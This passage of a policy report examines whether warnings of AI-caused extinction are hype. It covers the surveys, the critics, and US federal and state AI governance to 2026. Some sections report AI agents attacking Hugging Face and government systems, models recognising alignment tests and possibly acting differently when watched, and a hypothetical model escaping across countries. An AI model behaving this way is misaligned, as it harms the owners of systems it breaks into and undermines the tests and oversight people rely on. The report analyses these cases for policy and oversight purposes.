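The most developed version of this criticism is the idea of "deep hype". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines it as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can check it now. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment when a milestone passes, but AGI hype can escape this because people do not agree on what AGI is. In one leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

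Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters describe AGI as close when they want investment and distant when someone asks for results, and that fear helps to keep this going. He calls extinction risk a "wishful worry", David Brock's phrase for an imagined threat that overshadows urgent problems. In his view, this worry also lets technology leaders pose as guardians of humanity's future.

The description fits Irving's 50%, which has no date, so no single year's events could prove it wrong. It does not fit Williams's three-year forecast, or the 50% chance of AGI by 2028 that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated in 2011. The paper is also theoretical, and interprets statements by AI leaders without measuring whether frightening ones bring in more money. Belsunces Gonçalves expected the talk of existential risk to support calls for unregulated progress, but in 2026 many of those raising the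 alarm wanted regulation or a slowdown.

### Whether researchers outside the companies are as worried

The most direct reply came in October from the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that experts with no company ties are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

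Alexander supports the first claim mainly with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

Worried people might be more likely to answer the survey, so the sampling matters. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains its methods in its *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the similar 2023 round. It wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and the group paid people to take part. It received replies from 2,778 of 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

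The median estimate in 2023 was 5% on three of the four questions about extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% on the fourth, so Alexander's 2024 figure might reflect rising concern or just a different wording. On one wording, a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2% even though the median was 5%.

The other 85% of researchers did not reply, so their views are unknown. Even if they all put the risk at zero, about 7.5% of those contacted would have put it at 5% or more. That extreme is unlikely, because only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate among those who had given those effects little or no thought was also 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges that its known links to the AI safety community could have influenced who replied, but it found similar results among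 groups less likely to recognise its name.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates strong self-selection. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the question. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

The survey shows that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers outside the big companies, but not that they are as worried as the people who made news in September. The individual figures below come from Axios, Alexander and the article on mathematicians.

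| Who | Estimate | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | By 2100 | Extinction |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | By 2100 | Extinction |
| AI researchers, middle answer in 2023 | 5% | None given | Extinction or severe loss of power |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Ten years | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | None given | Extinction |
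| Paul Christiano | 50% | Shortly after human-level AI | "Doom" |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Three years, without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | None given | Extinction |

These estimates cover different outcomes and time spans, though journalists often compare them directly. Hubinger's 10% within ten years is far more alarming than a researcher's 5% with no time limit, which also includes a milder outcome. The people with the best general forecasting record gave the lowest figure, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

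Alexander also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Bengio wasn't, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned so that he could speak freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and says he isn't worried. People with a financial interest in AI can evidently hold either opinion.

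### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's evidence on Amodei is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also mentions his 2016 work on AI's risks. Altman also wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

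This rules out the theory that the companies invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, but executives may still emphasise an old belief when it suits them. Long-held beliefs can also be poorly founded. Amodei's 2013 opinion shows that he was sincere, but it predates the models of 2026 and so is not evidence about them. His call to slow down is different, because he says that the speed of progress since about the summer helped persuade him.

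People who think AI will be immensely powerful are also more likely to start AI companies. That belief would then explain both the investment and the fear without any plan to deceive, as Brown argued about biotechnology. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting him decide how fast the industry should move, and nothing Alexander found in the archives refutes that objection.

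### Whether such a plot would be foolish

Companies with dangerous products have usually played the danger down. Belsunces Gonçalves himself recalls how corporations manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation. AI companies have instead publicised the worst harm their products could do, and politicians have taken the warnings seriously. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. A company that only wanted a higher share price would be taking a considerable risk by inviting that response.

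Still, companies could have planned the warnings as advertising even if the plan was foolish, and the warnings could have had that effect without any plan. The accusation about regulation is easier to test because anyone can read the proposed rules. A licence that every developer must buy would protect large firms from small ones. Duties that apply only above a high threshold, like the EU's presumption at 10²⁵ calculations, fall mainly on large firms, though a challenger would meet them as it grew. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supported legislation on testing the most advanced models, so the details of the testing requirement matter more than his reasons for wanting it.

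A general slowdown might also suit Anthropic, which Karpf says is winning the race, because it could preserve the company's lead. But Altman and Musk, whose companies would be stuck behind, also welcomed the idea. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which gives competitors time to catch up.

The delay set Anthropic back modestly. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it probably lost less progress than that. The delay makes it more believable that Amodei is worried, though one might expect a company that took a 10% chance of extinction literally to give up more.

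### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three experiments on whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

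Reading headlines about catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried more about these immediate harms than about extinction. These results are good evidence against the simple idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among different risks.

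Hoes and Gilardi's study doesn't settle whether extinction warnings distract governments from AI's more immediate harms. It measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, whereas the autumn's coverage lasted for weeks. Parliaments also have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so an issue can get less attention even if people care about it as much as before. The EU's decision to delay its rules on AI in hiring and credit while keeping those on powerful models is the kind of outcome critics fear, but lobbying and the lack of standards explain it at least as well.

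Morris (2026), in *VET*, suggests that narratives of doom might distract the public from more pressing problems, but does not test this. Morris also mentions a harm that has already happened, when in early 2026 someone attacked Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters.

Jones describes a different mechanism, in which people hear so many exaggerated warnings that they no longer know what to believe. He thinks this weakens warnings about dangers he considers serious, such as rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test for this kind of false-alarm effect, and research on tornado warnings suggests that any such effect would be smaller than Jones fears.

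### Motive, record and evidence

Much of the argument between Alexander and the sceptics mixes up what speakers gain, how often they have been right, and what evidence they give. A bad answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Coxon's motives look fairly good. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which Alexander does not mention, but a post accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their value. He may have enjoyed the attention. But a suspicious motive can at most make a warning worthless as testimony. The listener should then return to whatever estimate the other evidence supports, as with an unreliable pandemic forecaster.

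Ball is partly right that people in AI have made many wrong predictions. But their misses, such as those about radiologists and robotaxis, have mostly concerned effects on the wider world, and they predicted AI's progress in mathematics better than outside forecasters did. Extinction would require both very capable systems and a long chain of consequences outside the laboratory, and industry insiders deserve more trust on the capabilities than on the consequences.

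Jones writes that none of the earlier alarms, including fear of losing control, has come to pass. He published that in October 2026, three months after that fear had come true on a small scale in the attack on Hugging Face. The absence of extinction so far is also weak evidence against Hubinger's 10% estimate. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, leaving a 97% chance of no extinction in the first three.

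Williams's forecast is easier to test. He gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving to September 2029 without regulation or a slowdown. If that happens, his estimate of the risk will look much too high. If governments do regulate AI, the forecast will no longer apply, and he could reasonably say that the warning worked.

Coxon's evidence was thin. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure might make it do later. The claim that models recognise when someone is testing them was more specific. Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried could be tested with an anonymous survey. But Axios called the warnings impossible to validate, though it also thought ignoring them would be reckless.

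The usual explanation of how AI might become uncontrollable is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Hattiangadi and colleagues consider this pure speculation. They argue that nobody can say precisely how to build AGI, that progress may stall at any of several bottlenecks, and that if people don't know how to build machines smarter than themselves, there is little reason to expect their machines to do so. They conclude that the chance of disaster is vanishingly small.

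The bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they don't justify calling its probability vanishingly small. That would require confidence that it won't happen, and not knowing how it would happen only justifies uncertainty. Engineers have also built systems that beat them at chess and mathematics without knowing how to play or prove things at that level themselves. AI may already speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, which is one reason measurements would be more useful than either side's intuitions.

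### What anyone can check without trusting the companies

Some claims behind the warnings do not depend on anyone's honesty. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) supports Coxon's remark about testing. It reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This makes reassuring test results less valuable, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

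| Claim | Independent check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving quickly | Outside groups run their own tests | METR confirms this on checkable tasks; Epoch finds weaker results on open-ended work |
| Agents can leave a test and attack other systems | Records held by the victim and by regulators | It has happened, at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Models often recognise tests | Government evaluators examine them | Confirmed for at least one leading model |
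| Company staff fear extinction | Old documents, resignations, anonymous surveys | Clear for several named people, unclear for staff as a whole |
| AI will soon improve itself without people | Regular reports on how much research AI does | Companies hold most of the data |
| Self-improving AI would cause extinction | None in advance | Disputed |

The two claims that matter most are the hardest to check. Chan and colleagues recommend reports from companies, which would improve the evidence on self-improvement if companies used the same measurement each time. No inspection can settle the final claim, so officials will have to act on a rough estimate.

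That estimate can be much lower than Hubinger's. If his figure is a hundred times too high, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 a year. At the earlier figure of £9 trillion for a national disaster, which is very low for extinction, a British programme that reduced the expected loss by 1% would still be worth £9 million a year. An official who regards the September warnings as mostly salesmanship could approve that budget. A demand to halt all AI development would need much better evidence, because the benefits lost would be far larger.

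## The United States: federal and state preparation for AI, 2023 to 2026

The companies whose staff raised the alarm in September 2026 are American, so the US government has more power over them than the British government or the EU does. In 2023 it ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on them. It dropped the requirement in 2025, and in 2026 began asking companies to voluntarily let it test new models. Meanwhile, three states passed laws on advanced AI, but Congress had passed no comparable law.

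### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on overseeing AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined the 15 hours of testimony and found three claims that witnesses and senators kept repeating: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect the country's values and its lead over China. In Leach's view, senators accepted all three without real evidence.

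The study is most convincing on the benefits. In the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. Two months later the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He did not repeat Altman's caveat, much as von der Leyen dropped the caveat from her own forecast between two speeches.

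Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the second hearing that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach points out that Russell gave no evidence at the hearing. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell had reached a similar figure by supposing that AI would raise the world's yearly output from about $76 trillion to $750 trillion. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra $674 trillion every year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. The arithmetic is correct, but a senator would want evidence for the assumption that AI will make the world about ten times richer.

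Leach is less convincing on where the senators' beliefs came from. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker said the AI genie could not be put back in the bottle, four months before an Nvidia executive used the same image. At the same hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI built on Chinese Communist values, 11 months before the company chief whom Leach quotes warned against China's approach. The senators may already have held these ideas. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but in the study's own list, only eight of the 21 have that label without qualification. Another five had partial or former links, and some of those came to criticise the companies.

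Blumenthal thought a pause in AI development would not happen, but he still wanted to regulate the technology. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of the most advanced models. Congress did not pass the proposal.

### An order that lasted 15 months

President Joe Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order applied mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws. It dealt with privacy, discrimination and lost jobs as well as security. Its most important requirement for companies applied to developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the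 model from theft and what their safety tests had found.

The government also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal. Biden's order could be revoked without a vote because it rested on a president's decision, just as Britain's xenotransplantation authority rested on a minister's. Ending the reporting duty saved companies little, because it had cost them little, and the government lost its only compulsory source of information about the most powerful models.

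In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept much of the institute's expertise and continued to test models, with the companies' consent, for dangers such as help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Britain's institute had also kept much of its expertise after dropping "safety" from its name.

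The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly promoted AI, and Trump signed an order the day it was released to speed up permits for data centres. But the plan also included instructions for CAISI to assess the national security risks of leading models, and for agencies to add AI to their cyber incident response plans. These measures were sensible, though none required companies to do anything.

### What David Sacks concluded from GPT-5

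OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. Soon afterwards David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the "doomers" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies kept overtaking one another.

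Sacks was right to compare a theory with what happened, but a close race in August 2025 is strong evidence against a fast takeover only if the theory predicted that one company would have pulled away by then. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April, has AI taking over AI research only in 2027.

Suppose someone gave such a scenario a 20% chance, and thought a close race in August 2025 was 80% likely if the scenario was right and 95% likely if it was wrong. Seeing the close race should lower their estimate to about 17%. If they had instead thought a close race was only 10% likely under the scenario, their estimate should fall below 3%. Sacks wrote as if the second case applied, but the first better describes what most of the worried forecasters had said.

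Users' disappointment was also a poor measure of capability. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the system seem worse than it was. On METR's tests, GPT-5 was roughly in line with the earlier trend. This result was a fair reason to doubt the fastest forecasts for 2025, as Greenblatt did, but not to doubt the whole idea. The trend has continued since.

Sacks's point about competition has held up better, since the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI still roughly tie on ordinary benchmarks. But close competition doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while several companies were nearly tied. Close competition may even cause some accidents, because a company with rivals just behind it loses more by spending a month on safety.

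### Testing returns, if companies agree

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw it as a sharp change of direction. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the order as focused on cybersecurity. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

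This was stronger than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because officials learn more by testing a model than by reading a company's account of its own tests. But it was also much weaker, because a company with something to hide could decline testing.

The administration also kept promoting AI. Days later, a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt it faster, while telling them to guard models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In August the administration settled the details of the voluntary scheme (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It kept the rules private, which made smaller AI companies unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew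 the questions could train a model to pass them. There is less reason to keep the procedure secret, since outsiders cannot judge whether a scheme works without knowing what it requires.

### "Hoax" and "Super Intelligence"

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That afternoon he repeated the claim to a conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's Jensen Huang put him on speakerphone. Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the elections, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax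 Buster* (2026).

Trump gave two reasons that can be examined. He said the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he considers another hoax. But the planet has warmed much as climate scientists expected, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt their warnings about AI. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Scott Alexander had noticed the same oddity and took it as a sign that the warnings were sincere, while Trump took it as a sign of conspiracy. The oddity doesn't prove either view. Neither of Trump's arguments addresses the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened.

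In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Even a clever president who was right about the risk of extinction from AI would not be enough protection, because staff with the right tools have to detect and stop incidents like these.

Two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump hosted AI executives and signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the era of "Super Intelligence". Agencies had to use the new term in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Few researchers think superintelligence exists yet.

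Brown, the sociologist of biotechnology, argued that inflated hopes and inflated fears come together. In September 2026 the White House tried to keep the hopes and drop the fears by adopting the industry's grandest name for AI while rejecting the danger that many AI developers associate with that name. Someone may reasonably think that AI will be both immensely powerful and controllable, but that position needs an argument about control, not just a new name.

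At the same meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks thought the companies were now accepting responsibility. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord has no legal penalty for a company that ignores it, but it could still do some good if the outside evaluators publish what they find, since companies dislike public embarrassment.

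### Bessent's complaint and the channel with China

On 3 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI leaders' "alarmism without solutions" was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He has a point about people who run companies, since Evan Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it has no solution. Amodei had also proposed that companies slow down together, and Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination.

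Bessent's answer to executives who feared losing control was "Well, then they should slow down." A company that slows down alone may lose its place to another, and companies that agree to slow down together could face trouble under competition law. The government could help with both problems, for instance by setting a common testing period or giving safety agreements legal protection.

He was more constructive about resilience. Courtenay Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that he said the country needed to worry more about defence as well as the race for better models. He also said reviews of new models were voluntary for now, but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed on despite safety concerns.

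Bessent had already met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent's proposal left out the dispute over chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier to accept. The two officials discussed runaway AI agents, and terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

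By 26 September the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But Trump said around then that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, and on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

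Calling an AI takeover a hoax is in tension with arranging to warn a rival about runaway agents, but the two positions are not strictly contradictory, because officials can dismiss the risk of extinction and still fear a serious accident. The risk of such an accident is reason enough to have the channel. If one country's AI system started attacking the other's power grids, a quick message could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel would also cost very little.

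A channel for warning another country works only if that country answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government must also know about an incident before it can send a warning, and the US government depends on companies to tell it.

### Three state laws

California came closest to a strict law in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

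| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

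New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and California's strictest requirements start at the same threshold, so small firms avoid most of the cost. Illinois's audit requirement may be the most valuable, because the other laws mostly rely on companies to describe their own precautions accurately.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Under California's law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so it may have fallen outside the law. Legislators had prepared for disasters rather than for warning signs like this one.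 A duty to report any unauthorised access to somebody else's computers would cover the attack.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

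Companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules, and a single federal law with the same duties would be better than three state laws. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove most of the binding duties American developers have.

In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI models for federal testing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own federal plan that week and that Altman was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should make the big choices about AI, and that only the government has the classified intelligence and secure facilities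 to test for some dangers. That is true, but a company that helps write its own rules can still shape them to suit itself. By early December Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI.

### Did superintelligence talk mislead policy?

Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023), then at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, gave an early warning about hype in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He doubted that superintelligence was near because data and computing power were getting more expensive and AI systems still made up facts. Three more years of rapid progress have weakened those doubts. He also advised asking whether fear of superintelligence diverts resources from existing problems, justifies costly policies or shuts people out of the debate, and those questions are still useful.

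On diversion, he pointed out that the voluntary promises companies made to the White House in 2023 covered only future models more powerful than any on the market. Altman had likewise proposed licences for future systems while avoiding questions about privacy and copyright. But when the government rejected fears of superintelligence in 2025, attention did not return to everyday harms. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order ended its measures on discrimination along with the reports on powerful models. It is hard to explain why both kinds of protection ended together if one had been growing at the other's expense.

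None of the state laws requires a licence to train a model, the costly policy that worried O'Shaughnessy most. Of his concerns, the one about exclusion looks best supported. Technology executives filled the seats at a White House meeting in September 2026, and the rules of the testing scheme were private. But the president, who led the meeting, considered fears about AI a hoax, so something other than those fears had kept everyone else out.

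The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". The institute said such talk makes the technology seem to have its own momentum and casts officials as helpers in a race. It compared this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, without getting the results it had promised.

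The argument explains promotion well, since both Biden and Trump backed the industry partly because they expected so much from it. It explains weak protection less well. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, thought AGI was close, and Biden's government imposed the reporting duty. Sacks thought the fast scenarios had failed, and he opposed regulation. Officials have argued against rules both on the grounds that AI is advancing so fast that America must not fall behind, and on the grounds that progress is too slow to leave anything to guard against. The forecasts are probably not driving the policy, since opposite forecasts have been used to support it.

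### China, industry and party

Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most often. He wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and Bessent said the United States must not lose its lead. The concern is real, but it was just as real under Biden, whose government limited chip exports to China and also required reports from developers. Rivalry may explain why neither administration slowed the technology, but it can't explain why Trump's dropped a reporting requirement that hadn't slowed anyone.

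Party politics is a better explanation for that change. Trump campaigned on repealing the order and repealed it within hours of taking office. All three states with laws on advanced AI had Democratic governors, and Trump has blamed Democrats for the panic. But the 99 to 1 vote, Hawley's bills with Blumenthal, and Ted Cruz's alarm in September show that Republicans in Congress are more divided than the White House's statements suggest.

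Industry influence is visible in the witness lists, the private rulebook and the accord, but the government listened to the part of the industry that agreed with it. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for more oversight, and Trump refused. Huang, whose company sells chips to all of them and would lose the most from a slowdown, thought the fears were overblown.

Each explanation is partly right, but outsiders cannot measure how much each one contributed. The change of June 2026 is the most instructive case, because China, the industry and the party in power were the same as a year earlier. Models, however, had become good enough at hacking that security agencies wanted to see them first. Officials who had resisted forecasts responded to an ability they could check.

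### What the federal government could do in an emergency

In the hypothetical escape from the section on Britain, the company notices the escape on day 1, and it reaches several countries by day 4. No federal law written for AI requires the company to tell the federal government. California's 15-day limit would require a report by day 16, or within 24 hours if the company saw an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour limit, once in force, would require a report by day 4. The company would probably call the FBI voluntarily before then.

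| Task | What the government has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model | CAISI's testers and the voluntary 30-day reviews | Depends on the company's cooperation |
| Put somebody in charge | A 2016 directive giving the FBI and the cybersecurity agency the lead in major cyber incidents | Written with human attackers in mind |
| Delete copies inside the country | Court warrants | Takes time, and stops at the border |
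| Stop a company running or selling a model | Bans on federal use, possibly wider emergency powers | No clear power made for this purpose |
| Warn China | The planned notification channel | Still a plan on 10 November |

The FBI could try to use such warrants to delete copies of a model from private servers. In April 2021 a court allowed it to delete, without asking the owners first, tools that hackers had left on hundreds of private American servers. But that operation came about six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws that let the hackers in, and the tools did not move to new servers when they were deleted, as a model might.

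A 1934 law also lets the president take over or close communications networks during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested this power on the internet, and a court might not accept a runaway program as a threat of war. Even if it did, shutting down networks to stop the program would also harm hospitals and banks.

The government has improvised in its dealings with one company, Anthropic. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld that label in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These episodes show that officials can act quickly against a developer, but they also show the danger of vague powers, which a government can use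 to win a dispute as easily as to prevent an accident.

More money would help in places. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and clear roles for each agency. Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If $100 billion were at stake, an $84 million budget would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that loss by 0.084 percentage points. If Amodei is exaggerating a hundredfold, the cut would have to be 8.4 points, which is a lot to expect from a testing centre. Measures that cost almost nothing would still be worth taking. Congress could require developers to report any escape to one federal office within a day, and the president could name the official who receives the reports.
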